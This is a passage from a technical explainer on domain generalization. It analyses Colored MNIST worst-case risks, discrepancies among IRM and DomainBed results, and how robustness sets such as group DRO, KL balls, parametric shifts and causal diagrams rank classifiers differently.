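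Differences in training affect ERM too, though less. In the domain with an agreement rate of 10%, its error is 82.9% in the IRM paper and 90.0% in DomainBed. The IRM paper used a fully connected network, and DomainBed used a small convolutional one. In the IRM paper, ERM classified 87.4% of the training images correctly, but no rule can be right on more than 85% of new images from those sources, so the network must have memorized some of the training images.

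*Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) credits DomainBed with showing that most of the gains in earlier papers came from inconsistent evaluation rather than better methods.

### Checking the figure for IRM

The IRM paper contains enough information to work out roughly how badly its own classifier could do. Let m and u again be the error rates on matching and mismatched images. The two sources have an average agreement rate of 85% and the test domain one of 10%, so

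$$\begin{aligned}
0.85\,m + 0.15\,u &= 0.292\\
0.10\,m + 0.90\,u &= 0.331
\end{aligned}$$

The solution is m = 28.4% and u = 33.6%. The classifier does only slightly worse when the colour is misleading, so it relies mainly on the digit.

The worst-case risk is at least 33.6%, because every colour is mismatched in one plausible target. It could be higher if the classifier makes more errors on one colour than the other, since the worst target might then contain only red images, for example.

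The label noise limits how much higher it could be. Among red images, let q be the share of digits from 5 to 9 that the classifier labels 1, and let p be the share of digits from 0 to 4 that it labels 1. A quarter of the labels are flipped, so its error rates on red images are

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{label 1:}\quad & 1 - 0.75\,q - 0.25\,p\\
\text{label 0:}\quad & 0.25\,q + 0.75\,p
\end{aligned}$$

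The classifier's two error rates on red images add up to 1 − (q − p)/2, which can't be less than 50%. Its two error rates on green images also add up to at least 50%. If the two labels are equally common, all four error rates add up to 2m + 2u = 124%. Green images account for at least 50 points of this, which leaves at most 74 for red. In a target with only red images, the classifier's risk is the average of its two error rates on red, so it is at most 37%. By symmetry, the same limit holds for a target with only green images.

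The worst-case risk of the original IRM classifier is therefore between about 34% and 37%, far below the reported 65%. Neither memorization nor variation between runs can account for the difference. If the classifier's error were two percentage points higher on new images from the source domains than on the training images, the upper limit would rise only to 39%. For a run two standard deviations worse than average in the test domain, the upper limit would be about 42%.

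An error in the search is unlikely to explain the difference either. A search that stops early would make the gap smaller. Badly drawn digits could make the worst-case figure too high, but the classifier that CRO trained on generated images had a worst-case error of only about 25%, so the digits must have been legible at least to a classifier trained on them. A classifier trained on real images could still have misclassified some.

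The most likely explanation is that Jalaldoust and colleagues' IRM classifier relied much more on colour than the original. For example, a classifier that follows colour on 53% of images and reads the digit perfectly on the rest has a worst-case risk of 65%. Its error in the source domains would be about 20%, compared with 29% for the original IRM classifier. It would be wrong about 60% of the time in the original test domain, so moving to the worst-case domain would add only 5 percentage points to its error.

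### How much of the gap comes from the harder domain?

Starting from the DomainBed averages with source validation, the gap breaks down as follows. All changes are in percentage points.

| | ERM | Group DRO | IRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| DomainBed average | 48% | 48% | 48% |
| Using the reversed domain alone | +42 | +42 | +42 |
| Reversing the remaining colours | +10 | +10 | +10 |
| Classifier, generated images or search | −5 | −10 | −35 |
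| Worst case reported in 2024 | 95% | 90% | 65% |

The third row assumes that DomainBed's classifiers do no worse than guessing when colours are random. If so, their error rates of 90% in the reversed domain mean that they misclassify practically every mismatched image.

Comparing the worst case with the reversed domain instead of the average removes most of the gap for ERM and group DRO. This requires no search, because the results for each held-out domain are in the appendix of the DomainBed paper. Going beyond the benchmark's own domains adds only 10 points.

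Starting from the IRM paper gives a different picture:

| | ERM | IRM |
|---|---|---|
| Error in the test domain | 83% | 33% |
| Moving to the worst-case domain | +8 to +9 | +1 to +4 |
| Classifier, generated images or search | +3 to +4 | +28 to +31 |
| Worst case reported in 2024 | 95% | 65% |

For IRM, the leftover difference is −35 points from one starting point and about +30 from the other. A harder domain can't explain the negative figure, because moving a fixed classifier to its worst-case domain never lowers its risk. It also can't explain most of the positive figure, given the upper limit of 37%. Both figures would be expected if the three papers used different IRM classifiers, with the 2024 one relying on colour less than DomainBed's and more than the original.

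A harder target domain can raise the error much more in other problems than in Colored MNIST, which is unusual because one of its held-out domains is nearly the worst possible. In Example 2, the classifier that uses the causes and W has an error of 50% in the chosen target. Jalaldoust and colleagues' search found a target where its error is about 90%, and the earlier hand calculation gives a true worst case of 100%. The classifier is a fixed formula, so training and selection don't contribute to this increase.

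### Do the benchmarks test robustness at all?

If none of a benchmark's domains is close to the worst case, even its hardest held-out domain may reveal little about a classifier's weaknesses. Such benchmarks seem to be common. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz note that Colored MNIST is the only one of their seven datasets in which the domain affects how images relate to labels. In the others, a new domain probably changes only what the images look like. *Spawrious* (2023) also notes that, apart from Colored MNIST, the DomainBed datasets don't contain explicit spurious correlations, meaning links between image features and labels that hold in training but may not hold elsewhere.

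*Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026) uses an earlier benchmark's terms for the two kinds of change. In a diversity shift, the test data come from a region of the input space that the training data don't cover, as when a model trained on photographs is tested on sketches. In a correlation shift, a spurious correlation in the training data is weaker or reversed in the test domain. The worst cases on Colored MNIST all come from correlation shift.

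On many popular benchmarks, classifiers that are more accurate in the source domains are also more accurate in the held-out domain, a pattern called "accuracy on the line". *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues, 2025) argues that this pattern results from badly chosen test domains, which don't include the harmful shifts that the benchmarks are supposed to test for. If so, the pattern doesn't show that spurious correlations do little harm in practice. In an interview with Stanford HAI for *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications*, Salaudeen criticized a tendency to assume that standard training on very large datasets guarantees accurate performance in use.

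Two ideal classifiers for Colored MNIST show how the choice of test domain can produce the pattern:

| Accuracy | In the sources | At 80% agreement | At 10% agreement | On mismatched images only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows colour | 85% | 80% | 10% | 0% |
| Reads the digit | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |

A benchmark that tested only at 80% agreement would rank the colour-follower first, and models with higher accuracy in the sources would also have higher accuracy in the test domain. The ranking changes once agreement falls below 75%. More generally, according to *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, a benchmark is informative if the misleading correlation reverses or becomes weak enough in the test domain.

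Whether the correlation does harm also depends on label noise. If less than 15% of labels were flipped, the digit would predict the label better than colour even in the sources, and ideal ERM would follow the digit. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) trained classifiers on Colored MNIST with varying amounts of label noise and tested them on images with correct labels and a weaker colour correlation. With little noise, accuracy in the two domains rose together. With more noise, classifiers that were more accurate in the training domain were less accurate in the test domain. The same reversal occurred on satellite images with noisy labels, but not when training stopped before the networks had memorized the noise.

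A test domain's average can also hide harmful cases. At an agreement rate of 80%, a fifth of the images are mismatched, and the digit reader is far better on those. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched for such subsets in widely used benchmarks. They found groups of test images on which models that are more accurate in the source domains tend to be less accurate, and report that these groups sometimes make up more than half of the test set. Subsets this large are less likely to be chance results of the search, particularly as their images share recognizable features.

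Large pretrained models raise a different problem, because they may have seen images much like the held-out ones. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) finds that the domains within standard benchmarks aren't well separated, and that CLIP, a model trained on a large collection of captioned images, is highly accurate on these benchmarks without further training. It concludes that they aren't challenging enough for large models and mentions contamination from the pretraining data as a possible reason. *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?* (2024) addresses this by scoring the images in five DomainBed datasets on how well a pretrained model already matches them with their labels, then evaluating training methods separately on the well-matched and poorly matched images. Some of the poorly matched images are mislabeled, so a prediction counted as an error may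 be correct.

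## How does this adversary compare with other ways of choosing a hard test distribution?

Many methods judge a classifier h by its highest risk over a set $\mathcal{P}$ of possible test distributions:

$$\max_{P \in \mathcal{P}} R_P(h)$$

Researchers often describe choosing a hard test distribution as a game in which an adversary sees the classifier and then picks, from a set $\mathcal{P}$, the distribution where the classifier does worst. In the causal search, $\mathcal{P}$ is the set of plausible target domains. Other methods use other sets, and which of two classifiers looks safer can depend on the set.

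The sets are easy to compare using the two ideal Colored MNIST classifiers from the previous section, one that predicts from the colour and one that predicts from the digit. The sources again have agreement rates of 80% and 90%. On an equal mix of data from both, the colour classifier is wrong 15% of the time and the digit classifier 25%. All figures for these two classifiers are hand calculations.

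### Mixtures and statistical distances

In group DRO, the adversary can choose any mixture of the sources. The agreement rate of a mixture is at least 80%, so the colour-follower's worst-case error is 20%, and group DRO ranks it above the digit reader. The method requires a record of which source each example came from, but no causal knowledge.

Another common approach allows every distribution Q in a ball of radius ρ around the training distribution P. Yang, Scheidegger and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Robustness from Synthetic Environments*, point out that the ball limits the size of a shift without modelling how the shift arises. A ball large enough to cover the relevant shifts may also contain distributions that the data-generating mechanism can't produce, and a smaller ball may leave out relevant shifts.

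Colored MNIST shows how serious this problem can be. A popular distance is the KL divergence, the average of ln(Q/P) over cases drawn from Q. Let P be the pooled sources. The benchmarks' reversed domain, with an agreement rate of 10%, lies at a distance of

$$0.9 \ln\frac{0.9}{0.15} + 0.1 \ln\frac{0.1}{0.85} \approx 1.40$$

so the ball needs at least this radius to include it. But consider the distribution that contains only images whose digit points to the wrong label. These images make up a quarter of P, so the distance is ln 4, or about 1.39, and this distribution is in the ball too. The digit reader is wrong every time there, although no change in how colours are chosen could produce such a domain.

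With 0-1 loss, a KL ball can never favour the digit reader. The adversary gains the most risk for a given distance by making the classifier's errors more common and leaving everything else in proportion. The worst-case risk q therefore depends only on the source risk p:

$$q \ln\frac{q}{p} + (1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p} = \rho$$

until q reaches 100%. A higher p always gives a higher q, up to that limit:

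| Radius of the ball | Lowest agreement rate it includes | Follows colour | Reads the digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.095 | 68% | 32% | 45% |
| 0.46 | 43% | 57% | 71% |
| 1.40 | 10% | 90% | 100% |

Ranking classifiers by their worst case in such a ball therefore gives the same order as ranking them by source error. Thams, Oberst and Sontag (2022), in *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets*, make a related point about two standard measures of worst-case risk. One is the average loss over the worst share α of the training distribution, and the other is the highest expected loss within a KL ball of radius −ln α. For a classifier with 80% accuracy, both are 100% whenever α is 20% or less.

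The Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into another, also allows inputs that never occurred in training. Its radius is hard to choose as well. According to *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* (2026), a larger radius only worsens the existing theoretical bounds, so they don't reflect its practical benefits. The paper also studies an alternative that needs no radius, in which the loss may exceed a chosen baseline only in proportion to the distribution's distance from the training data.

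Other methods hold part of the distribution fixed. *Domain adaptation under structural causal models* (Chen and Bühlmann, 2020) describes two common assumptions: covariate shift, where only the distribution of the inputs changes, and label shift, where the distribution of the inputs given the label stays the same. Starting from the pooled sources, the worst covariate shift for both classifiers is a domain where the digit and the colour always disagree. The colour-follower is wrong about 35% of such images and the digit reader about 65%. Under label shift, the colour-follower's risk stays at 15% and the digit reader's at 25%. The colour-follower therefore has the lower risk under both assumptions, but neither assumption holds across the two sources, because colour and label agree more often in one than in the other.

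Yang and colleagues' own method needs only one source domain. It reweights the data according to the predicted value, and penalizes a predictor whose error varies across the reweighted domains. The reweighting doesn't change the probability of each outcome given the inputs. The method is designed for regression, but the same idea applied to classification wouldn't expose the colour-follower, because that predictor is wrong 15% of the time whichever label it predicts.

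A selection diagram that lets only the colour mechanism change reverses the ranking. The digit reader's risk stays at 25%, while the colour-follower's worst-case risk is 100%, in the domain where every colour is reversed. The causal search includes this domain, despite its KL distance of 1.90 from the pooled sources, because the search has no limit on distance.

### Bounded changes in named mechanisms

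A domain in which every colour is reversed may be unrealistic. Thams and colleagues also let the user name the mechanisms that may change, but they limit how much each one can change. They call the result a parametric robustness set.

In their simplest example, half of the patients are sick, and a classifier predicts disease from whether a doctor ordered a laboratory test and from the result if there is one. Doctors order the test for 73% of sick patients and 27% of healthy ones, so the order is itself a clue. Another hospital may have a different testing policy. The method has five steps:

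1. Describe the change with a few parameters δ. For a yes-or-no variable W with causes Z, the shift acts on the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)):

$$P_\delta(W=1 \mid Z) = \sigma\big(\eta(Z) + s(Z;\delta)\big)$$

Here η(Z) is the log-odds in the source, σ converts log-odds back to a probability, and s is a function the user chooses that equals 0 when δ = 0. For example, s = δ₀ raises or lowers testing for everyone, and s = δ₀ + δ₁Y allows an additional change for sick patients.

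2. Limit the size of the change, usually by requiring the length of δ to be at most λ.

3. Write the risk after the shift as a reweighted average over the source data, with weights

$$w_\delta = \frac{P_\delta(W \mid Z)}{P(W \mid Z)}$$

All the other mechanisms cancel, so nobody has to model how the test results, or the pixels of an image, arise.

4. Replace the risk by its second-order approximation around the source:

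$$R_\delta \approx R_0 + \delta^\top g + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H\, \delta$$

The gradient g and the matrix of second derivatives H are averages over the source data. With a single shift s = δ, they are

$$g = \mathbb{E}\big[\operatorname{cov}(\ell, W \mid Z)\big], \qquad H = \mathbb{E}\big[\operatorname{cov}\big(\ell, (W - \mathbb{E}[W \mid Z])^2 \mid Z\big)\big]$$

where ℓ is the loss. The gradient is positive if errors are more common when W = 1 among cases with the same Z.

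5. Find the δ that maximizes this quadratic function within the limit. The function may have several peaks, but this is a well-studied problem that specialized algorithms solve in polynomial time.

One could maximize the reweighted average directly, without the approximation. This is generally much harder, and the estimate becomes unreliable when a few cases receive very large weights.

For the colour-follower, let W indicate that the colour doesn't match the label. It equals 1 for 15% of the pooled data, and the classifier is wrong exactly then. This gives g = 0.15 × 0.85 = 0.1275 and H = 0.1275 × 0.7 ≈ 0.089:

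| Fall in the log-odds of agreement | Agreement rate | Exact risk | Approximate risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 85% | 15% | 15% |
| 1 | 68% | 32% | 32% |
| 2 | 43% | 57% | 58% |
| 4 | 9% | 91% | 137% |

The approximation is accurate for small shifts but gives an impossible risk for a large one. Thams and colleagues prove an upper bound on its error that depends on the squared size of the shift and on how much the relation between the loss and W changes as the shift grows to that size.

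The size limit determines which classifier does better in the worst case. The colour-follower does better if the log-odds can fall by at most 0.64, which keeps agreement above 75%, and the digit reader does better with any larger limit. Thams and colleagues find the same pattern in a version of their medical example that includes age. A model that uses only age has the same risk under every testing policy, but a model that also uses the test has a lower worst-case loss if the log-odds of testing change by the same amount for everyone, up to 1.5.

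The meaning of λ also depends on the choice of parameters. In Colored MNIST with λ = 1, the classifier that follows colour has a worst-case risk of 32% if the two labels share a single shift, but 26% if each label has its own shift and λ limits their combined length.

Thams and colleagues suggest choosing the limits by showing each worst case to experts and tightening the set if the result is unrealistic. They try this on their medical example, where the classifier's original accuracy is 75%:

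| Allowed change in testing | Worst-case policy | Worst-case accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Any | Doctors test every healthy patient and no sick ones | 16% |
| Limited difference between sick and healthy patients | Doctors test nobody | 50% |
| Same shift for everyone, with a limited fall in testing | Doctors test fewer patients in both groups | 69% |

The third set allows the share of patients tested to fall from 50% to about 30%. An earlier method instead limits the size of a subpopulation, by letting the adversary keep a fixed share of the sick patients and the same share of the healthy ones. In this example, that method returns the absurd policy in the first row whenever the share kept is below 27%.

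### The result on face images

Thams and colleagues tested the method on synthetic faces. A GAN generated each face from nine yes-or-no attributes, such as gender, youth, baldness and lipstick, and a classifier predicted gender from the image alone. The mechanisms of the other eight attributes could change, which gave 31 parameters. The researchers searched for a worst-case shift in each of 100 validation sets, then generated new faces from the shifted distribution to measure the classifier's actual accuracy.

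With λ = 2, average accuracy fell from 91.2% to 87.4%. In one typical shift, the share of older women who were bald rose from 4.7% to 10.9%, and the share of young women wearing lipstick fell from 92.4% to 86.8%. This shift lowered accuracy more than any of 400 random shifts of the same size. Directly maximizing the reweighted average lowered accuracy only to 88.9% and took about two seconds per search instead of a hundredth of a second.

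Larger limits led to larger drops, but the quadratic approximation then exaggerated them:

| Limit λ | Actual accuracy after the shift | Predicted by the approximation | Predicted by reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 87.4% | 86.3% | 86.3% |
| 6 | 73.6% | 71.1% | 71.5% |
| 10 | 64.8% | 46.6% | 62.5% |

Using the approximation to find a shift and reweighting to measure it gave the most reliable predictions at every limit tested. However, this combination didn't always find the worst shift. At λ = 10, direct maximization found a worse one that lowered accuracy to 59.6%, though its predicted accuracy was 13.0%.

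The method needs data on every variable whose mechanism may change and on that variable's causes. It can change how often bald people appear in the images, but not what an image of a bald person looks like. Thams and colleagues warn that a low worst-case loss can create false confidence if the chosen shifts leave out important real changes.

Reweighting can also understate the worst case when a hidden cause affects both X and Y, as in Example 3. The target there has X = 1 in 14% of cases. Reweighting source 1 to this share keeps the probability of Y given X unchanged and gives the classifier ¬x a risk of 18.6%. But changing the mechanism of X can also change that probability, and the true worst case is 95.75%. Jalaldoust and colleagues report a worst case of 18% for this classifier, which is close to the reweighted figure. This may be a coincidence, but it is also what one would expect if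 their simulation had in effect treated the relation between X and Y as fixed.

### When the sources don't settle the robust risk

If hidden causes are present, the adversary has two things to choose: how the target shifts, and which of the models that fit the sources is the true one. Kostin, Gnecco and Yang (2024), in *Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified*, study this situation in linear models. Each domain e follows

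$$X_e = A_e + \eta, \qquad Y_e = \beta^{\star\top} X_e + \xi$$

where X is a list of features and Y is a numerical outcome. Only the shift $A_e$ differs between domains. The coefficients β* and the joint distribution of the noise terms η and ξ are the same everywhere, and hidden causes may make the two noise terms correlated. One source has no shift and serves as the reference. The user supplies a matrix that limits the size of the target's shift in each direction, where a direction is a feature or a weighted combination of features.

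The robust risk of a predictor is its highest mean squared error over the allowed shifts. The source data determine this risk if the target shifts only in directions in which the sources also shifted. Two earlier methods, anchor regression and DRIG, rely on this. DRIG, as Yang and colleagues explain, minimizes

$$R_0(\beta) + \gamma \sum_e \omega_e \big(R_e(\beta) - R_0(\beta)\big)$$

where $R_0$ is the risk in the reference domain, $R_e$ the risk in source e and $\omega_e$ that source's weight. In linear models with suitable sources, this sum exactly equals the highest risk over a set of shifts in the observed directions, and a larger γ allows larger shifts.

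When the target shifts in a direction that the sources don't cover, the source data don't show whether a feature affects the outcome or is only correlated with it through a hidden cause. Kostin and colleagues therefore take a second maximum, over all the parameter values that fit the sources, and call the result the worst-case robust risk.

A case with one feature shows how it behaves. Suppose that the only source is the reference domain, that X and Y both have mean 0 and variance 1 there, and that their correlation is 0.5. The best predictor in the source is then 0.5X, with an error of 0.75. Suppose also that the true coefficient is known to lie between −1 and 1, and that the mean square of the target's shift is at most γ′. The worst-case robust risk of the predictor bX is

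$$\gamma'\,(1 + |b|)^2 + (1 - b + b^2)$$

The first part is the largest error the shift can add, which occurs when the true coefficient has the largest possible size and the opposite sign to b. The second part is the error in the source. The best choice of b is 0.5 if there is no shift, 0.25 if γ′ = 0.2, and 0 if γ′ is at least 0.5. With γ′ = 1, the ordinary predictor 0.5X has a worst-case robust risk of 3, compared with 2 for a predictor that ignores X.

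Kostin and colleagues prove a general formula with the same structure and an extra term for shifts in directions seen before. If the possible shift in new directions is large enough, the best predictor doesn't use those directions at all.

In their simulations, anchor regression handled larger shifts in familiar directions well, while the error of ordinary least squares kept rising. When the shifts were in new directions, the worst-case errors of both methods rose much more steeply than that of the predictor designed to minimize the worst-case robust risk.

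A similar pattern appears in gene-expression data from single cells. The task was to predict the activity of each of 28 genes from the three genes most strongly correlated with it. The training data combined ordinary cells with cells in which an experiment had suppressed one of the three. Anchor regression and DRIG did best when the test data came only from that same experiment. When some test data came from experiments on the other two genes, both methods did worse than ordinary least squares, and they fell further behind the new predictor as the share of such data grew.

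Kostin and colleagues describe partial transportability as conceptually related to their work but based on a causal graph, which their own method doesn't need. But their method does need a linear relationship, a limit on the target's shift and a limit on the size of the coefficients. Without the limit on the coefficients, the worst-case robust risk can be infinite. Their model also excludes changes in how the outcome arises.

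### An adversary without a graph

All the sets so far tie the target to the sources, and all except the distance balls and mixtures also require some claim about how the data arise. In *Rural Readiness*, Dwork, Ghasemi and Hu (2026) assume no link between the target and the sources. They want to use data from well-funded hospitals to build diagnostic tools for rural populations with little data of their own. Since the target can be any distribution, nobody can guarantee a low error on it, so they offer a relative guarantee.

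Let $\mathcal{F}$ be the set of classifiers under consideration and $D_1, \dots, D_k$ the sources. At least one classifier in $\mathcal{F}$ must have an error rate of at most α in every source. The benchmark set contains every classifier in $\mathcal{F}$ whose error rate is at most β in every source, where β is at least α. A learning algorithm succeeds if its output $\hat f$ satisfies

$$\operatorname{err}_{D'}(\hat f) \;\le\; \max_{f \text{ in the benchmark set}} \operatorname{err}_{D'}(f) + \varepsilon \qquad \text{for every target } D'$$

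So $\hat f$ must do almost as well in every target as the worst classifier that the sources haven't ruled out. Any member of the benchmark set meets this condition automatically. Dwork and colleagues argue that without a link between the sources and the target, the data give no reason to prefer one remaining classifier to another.

Suppose $\mathcal{F}$ contains only the colour-follower and the digit reader, and the error threshold β is 25%. Both meet this threshold on the two usual source domains. In the domain with 10% agreement, the guarantee then only limits error to 90%, which is the colour-follower's error there. Adding a mostly reversed domain to the sources rules out the colour-follower, and the limit drops to the digit reader's 25%. Lowering β can do harm, because with only the two usual sources and a β of 20%, the colour-follower still meets the threshold and the digit reader doesn't.

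How many examples does this take? Let d be the VC dimension of $\mathcal{F}$, the largest number of inputs that its classifiers can label in every possible way, and let δ be the allowed probability of failure. Dwork and colleagues show that in the hardest cases, the total number of examples needed is, up to logarithmic factors,

$$\frac{\beta}{(\beta-\alpha)^2}\; k\,\big(d + \log(1/\delta)\big)$$

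which is of order dk. Their proof that fewer won't do uses one good classifier and many decoys, each of which fails in exactly one source. The learner can rule out all the decoys only by taking enough examples from every source.

The cost falls sharply if a classifier may stay in the benchmark set despite failing in a small share γ of the sources. The factor k then becomes 1/γ:

$$\frac{\beta}{(\beta-\alpha)^2}\;\frac{1}{\gamma}\,\big(d + \log(1/\delta)\big)$$

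For a fixed γ, this is of order d, regardless of the number of sources. With 1,000 sources and γ = 1%, for example, the number falls to about a tenth. The algorithm doesn't need data from every source because a classifier that fails in more than a share γ of them will probably fail somewhere in a large enough random sample.

The relaxation also weakens the guarantee, because the larger benchmark set may contain a worse classifier. If one source in a hundred has mostly reversed colours and the rest have agreement rates between 80% and 90%, the strict rule excludes the colour-follower, but the relaxed rule with γ = 1% lets it back in. The relaxation therefore suits cases where an unusual source is probably a data error, but it is risky when that source is the only evidence of what the target could be like.

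A few labelled examples from the target don't reduce the number of source examples needed in the worst case. According to Dwork and colleagues, they help only once there are about $(d + \log(1/\delta))/\varepsilon^2$ of them, which is enough to learn from the target alone.

### Bounds on the effects of interventions

Sets of causal models are useful for more than studying a classifier's risk. *Evaluating and Learning Robust Bandit Policies Under Uncertain Causal Mechanisms* (2025) uses mathematical programming over a class of SCMs to represent the plausible conditions in which a policy (a rule for choosing actions) might have to work.

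*Generalised Transportability via Causal Abstractions* (Felekis, Giampouras and colleagues, 2026) bounds the effects of interventions in an unseen target. Its method, TraCA, takes an SCM of the source as given and allows limited changes in named mechanisms and in the noise. It then learns one map from the source to the target, choosing the map with the smallest mismatch in the worst allowed target. The remaining mismatch gives an interval for the effect of each intervention. One TraCA map covers many interventions, whereas the search of Jalaldoust and colleagues must solve a new problem for each quantity. However, the practical algorithm assumes linear mechanisms, and the user must choose the limits on the changes. In the published tests, the intervals contained the true effect when these limits were wide enough for the actual shift. Some intervals were too wide to be informative unless the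 user also specified the likely direction of a mechanism's change.

### What each set requires

The sets differ in what the user has to supply and in how the two Colored MNIST classifiers compare:

| Allowed targets | What the user must supply | Follows colour | Reads the digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtures of the sources | Which source each example came from | 20% | 25% |
| Covariate shift from the pooled data | The claim that labels depend on inputs in a fixed way | 35% | 65% |
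| KL ball of radius 1.40 | The radius | 90% | 100% |
| Log-odds of agreement fall by at most 1 | The mechanism that may change, and a size limit | 32% | 25% |
| Log-odds of agreement fall by at most 2 | The mechanism that may change, and a size limit | 57% | 25% |
| Any colour mechanism | The mechanism that may change | 100% | 25% |
| Any distribution at all | Nothing | 100% | 100% |

The digit reader does better only under the three sets that specify the colour mechanism, because there the user has ruled out changes in the label noise. The adversary could otherwise use such changes against the digit reader. If the label noise can change, the 25% figure is wrong, and no amount of source data would reveal the mistake.

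Limiting the size of the change makes the worst case more realistic only if the limit is about right, and the sources may be a poor guide to it. The log-odds of agreement differ by 0.81 between the two sources. If someone took this as the largest likely fall from the pooled rate, they would report a worst-case risk of 28% for the colour-follower. The benchmarks' reversed domain requires a fall of 3.93, nearly five times as much, and the colour-follower is wrong 90% of the time there. The causal search avoids this error because it puts no limit on the colour mechanism, but it includes domains that may never occur. The two approaches can be combined by adding a size limit to the target's colour mechanism in Neural-TR and reporting how the worst case rises as the limit grows.

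## When should a worst-case figure be believed?

A worst-case risk depends on the selection diagram used to compute it, but source data can test only part of that diagram. Changing a single arrow can move the risk from 10% to 100%.

### How one arrow changes the figure

Take the colour-follower and the digit reader from Colored MNIST again, and suppose the only source has an agreement rate of 90%. The target may differ from it in how digits lead to labels, in how labels lead to colours, in both or in neither. These are the worst-case risks, by hand:

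| Mechanisms that may change | Follows colour | Reads the digit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 25% |
| Colour | 100% | 25% |
| Labelling | 10% | 100% |
| Both | 100% | 100% |

If nothing can change, the target is identical to the source and both classifiers keep their source risk. If the colours can change, the target may reverse them all. If only the labelling can change, the target may give every digit from 0 to 4 the label 1 and every other digit the label 0, so the digit reader is always wrong. The colour-follower is still wrong only 10% of the time, because the colour matches the new label as often as it matched the old one.

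Which classifier is safer therefore depends on the diagram. The 25% that Jalaldoust and colleagues report for the grey-scale classifier depends on their assumption that every domain has the same annotation mechanism. That assumption could fail if another team labelled the images by different rules.

Adding an arrow from a selection node can never lower the worst-case risk, because every target that was plausible before remains plausible. A missing arrow can therefore make the figure too low. An unnecessary arrow is a safer mistake because the figure is still a valid upper limit, but that limit may be too high to be useful, like the 100% for both classifiers in the last row.

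Training against the worst case makes a missing arrow more dangerous, because a classifier can lower its worst-case risk by relying on mechanisms that the diagram shows as fixed. In Example 2, CRO, which retrains a classifier on the worst-case domains that the search finds, arrives at $h_3$. That classifier repeats Z, whose mechanism the diagram shows as fixed. If that mechanism can change, Z may be the opposite of Y in the target, which would make $h_3$ always wrong. The classifier $h_2$, which uses only the causes, would still be wrong just 20% of the time.

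The worst case also depends on the arrows between the variables. In Example 3, removing the hidden cause of X and Y from the diagram would lower the worst case from 95.75% to 18.6%, the figure that reweighting source 1 gave earlier. The source data can't be used to tell which diagram is right, because the two sources needn't have any mechanism in common, and so any pair of source distributions fits both diagrams.

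### What source data can refute

Differences between sources are easy to detect. With 1,000 images from each Colored MNIST source, the gap between agreement rates of 90% and 80% is about six standard errors. A gap that large rules out any diagram in which the two sources share the colour mechanism. Similarly, if labels contradicted the digit 25% of the time in one source and 35% in the other, the sources couldn't share the labelling mechanism.

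Data from a single source can also refute a causal graph. In the hospital example, the graph A → Y → T implies that age provides no further information about the test result once we know whether the patient has the disease. If healthy people over 60 test positive more often than younger healthy people, the graph is wrong. Even if the data pass this check, the graph could still be wrong, because T → Y → A implies the same thing.

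What no amount of source data can show is which mechanisms the target shares with the sources. Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026), in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, give an example with two causes of a numerical outcome Y and two effects:

$$Y = X_1 + X_2 + U_Y, \qquad X_3 = Y + U_3 + \mu_3, \qquad X_4 = Y + U_4 + \mu_4$$

The noise terms and the two causes all have variance 1. The constants $\mu_3$ and $\mu_4$ and the averages of the causes may depend on the domain. The two sources differ only in the average of $X_1$. In the target, the mechanisms of $X_1$, $X_2$ and $X_3$ each shift by $t$.

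Testing the sources shows that the relation between $X_1$ and Y is the same in both. Invariant causal prediction (ICP), an established method, runs this test on every set of features and keeps the features common to all the sets that pass. Here it keeps only $X_1$. But a predictor that uses only $X_1$ misses the shift in $X_2$, so its mean squared error in the target is 2 + t², which has no upper limit. Tests on the sources did not reveal this risk because $X_2$ never changed between them.

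In real data, every set of features may fail the test. Kostin and colleagues tried to predict the activity of one gene from nine others, using ordinary cells and cells from three experiments that altered particular genes. ICP accepted none of the possible sets. Kostin and colleagues describe this gene network as highly confounded, with many unobserved variables.

Even unlabelled data from the target may not help. Suppose that in the target, the colour matches the class of the digit (0 to 4 or 5 to 9) in only 30% of images. This would happen if the labelling were unchanged and the agreement rate had dropped to 10%. It would also happen if the agreement rate were still 90% but labels now matched the digit only 25% of the time. The unlabelled images look exactly the same in both cases, but the risks are very different:

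| What changed | Follows colour | Reads the digit |
|---|---|---|
| Colour | 90% | 25% |
| Labelling | 10% | 75% |

One label could be enough to tell these two cases apart. When the digit and the colour indicate different labels, the actual label matches the digit 96% of the time in the first case and the colour 96% of the time in the second.

### When nobody knows the graph

Researchers rarely know the full causal graph, and for images and text they may not know which variables belong in it. Jalaldoust and colleagues concede that needing a graph arguably restricts their method to a narrow class of problems, and that text and images are difficult to reason about in causal terms. Their image example works because someone added the colour artificially and recorded it. In ordinary photographs, a classifier may rely on a background detail that the graph leaves out because nobody has listed it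 as a variable.

They suggest extending the method to partly known graphs, or to whole classes of graphs that fit the data equally well. One simple version would compute the worst-case risk under every diagram that someone considers possible, and take the highest:

$$\max_{\mathcal{G}^{\Delta} \text{ among the candidates}} R_{\mathcal{G}^{\Delta},\,\mathbb{P}}(h)$$

The highest figure across the candidate diagrams is a valid upper limit if the true diagram is one of them, but it can hide useful information. If one expert thinks that only the colours could change and another thinks that only the labelling could, the highest figure is 100% for both the colour-follower and the digit reader. Separate figures for each diagram would show that each classifier is vulnerable to only one of these changes, so the user would know what to investigate.

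When the causal graph is uncertain, Kostin and colleagues list candidate predictors instead of bounding the risk. In one of their examples, a model predicts skin cancer from two causes and two symptoms. The researcher knows that one symptom appears differently in the target population but isn't sure whether the other does. This leaves two candidates, one that uses only the causes and one that also uses the doubtful symptom. The list grows when the researcher knows less, and with no causal knowledge it contains every subset of the features, which is 1,024 subsets for ten features.

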